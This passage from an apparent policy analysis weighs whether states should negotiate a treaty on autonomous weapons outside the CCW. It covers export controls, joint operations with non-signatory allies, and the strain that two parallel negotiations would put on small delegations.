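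It could do so through exports. A member that promised not to help others build banned systems would have to stop its companies from selling sensors, engines or software for them. That would matter if the members included countries with large arms industries, such as France and Germany, which joined Brazil's statement in 2025. Soldiers from member states would also have to obey the rules in joint operations with allies that had not signed. Those allies might find it easier to follow the same limits on area and duration than to plan for two sets of rules, though the stronger partner often decides which rules apply.

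States can negotiate elsewhere without leaving the CCW. The 1996 protocol on mines and the Mine Ban Treaty have coexisted for decades. SIPRI (2025) described the end of 2026 as the time for states to decide whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing mechanisms, and they could reasonably extend one while building another. Campaigners could seek the two bans in a new treaty, where a majority could adopt them. In the CCW, they could press for testing and training requirements and for limits on time and area, which the major powers oppose less strongly.

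The main drawback of negotiating a treaty outside the CCW would be the demand on diplomats' attention, since small delegations cannot follow two negotiations properly. Panama already doubted that repeating the old discussions was worth the expense, and suggested that a group with a similar mandate should meet for no more than five days a year. If France and Germany also decided one forum was enough and stayed in the CCW, the outside treaty would lose the members whose arms industries would give it most of its practical effect.
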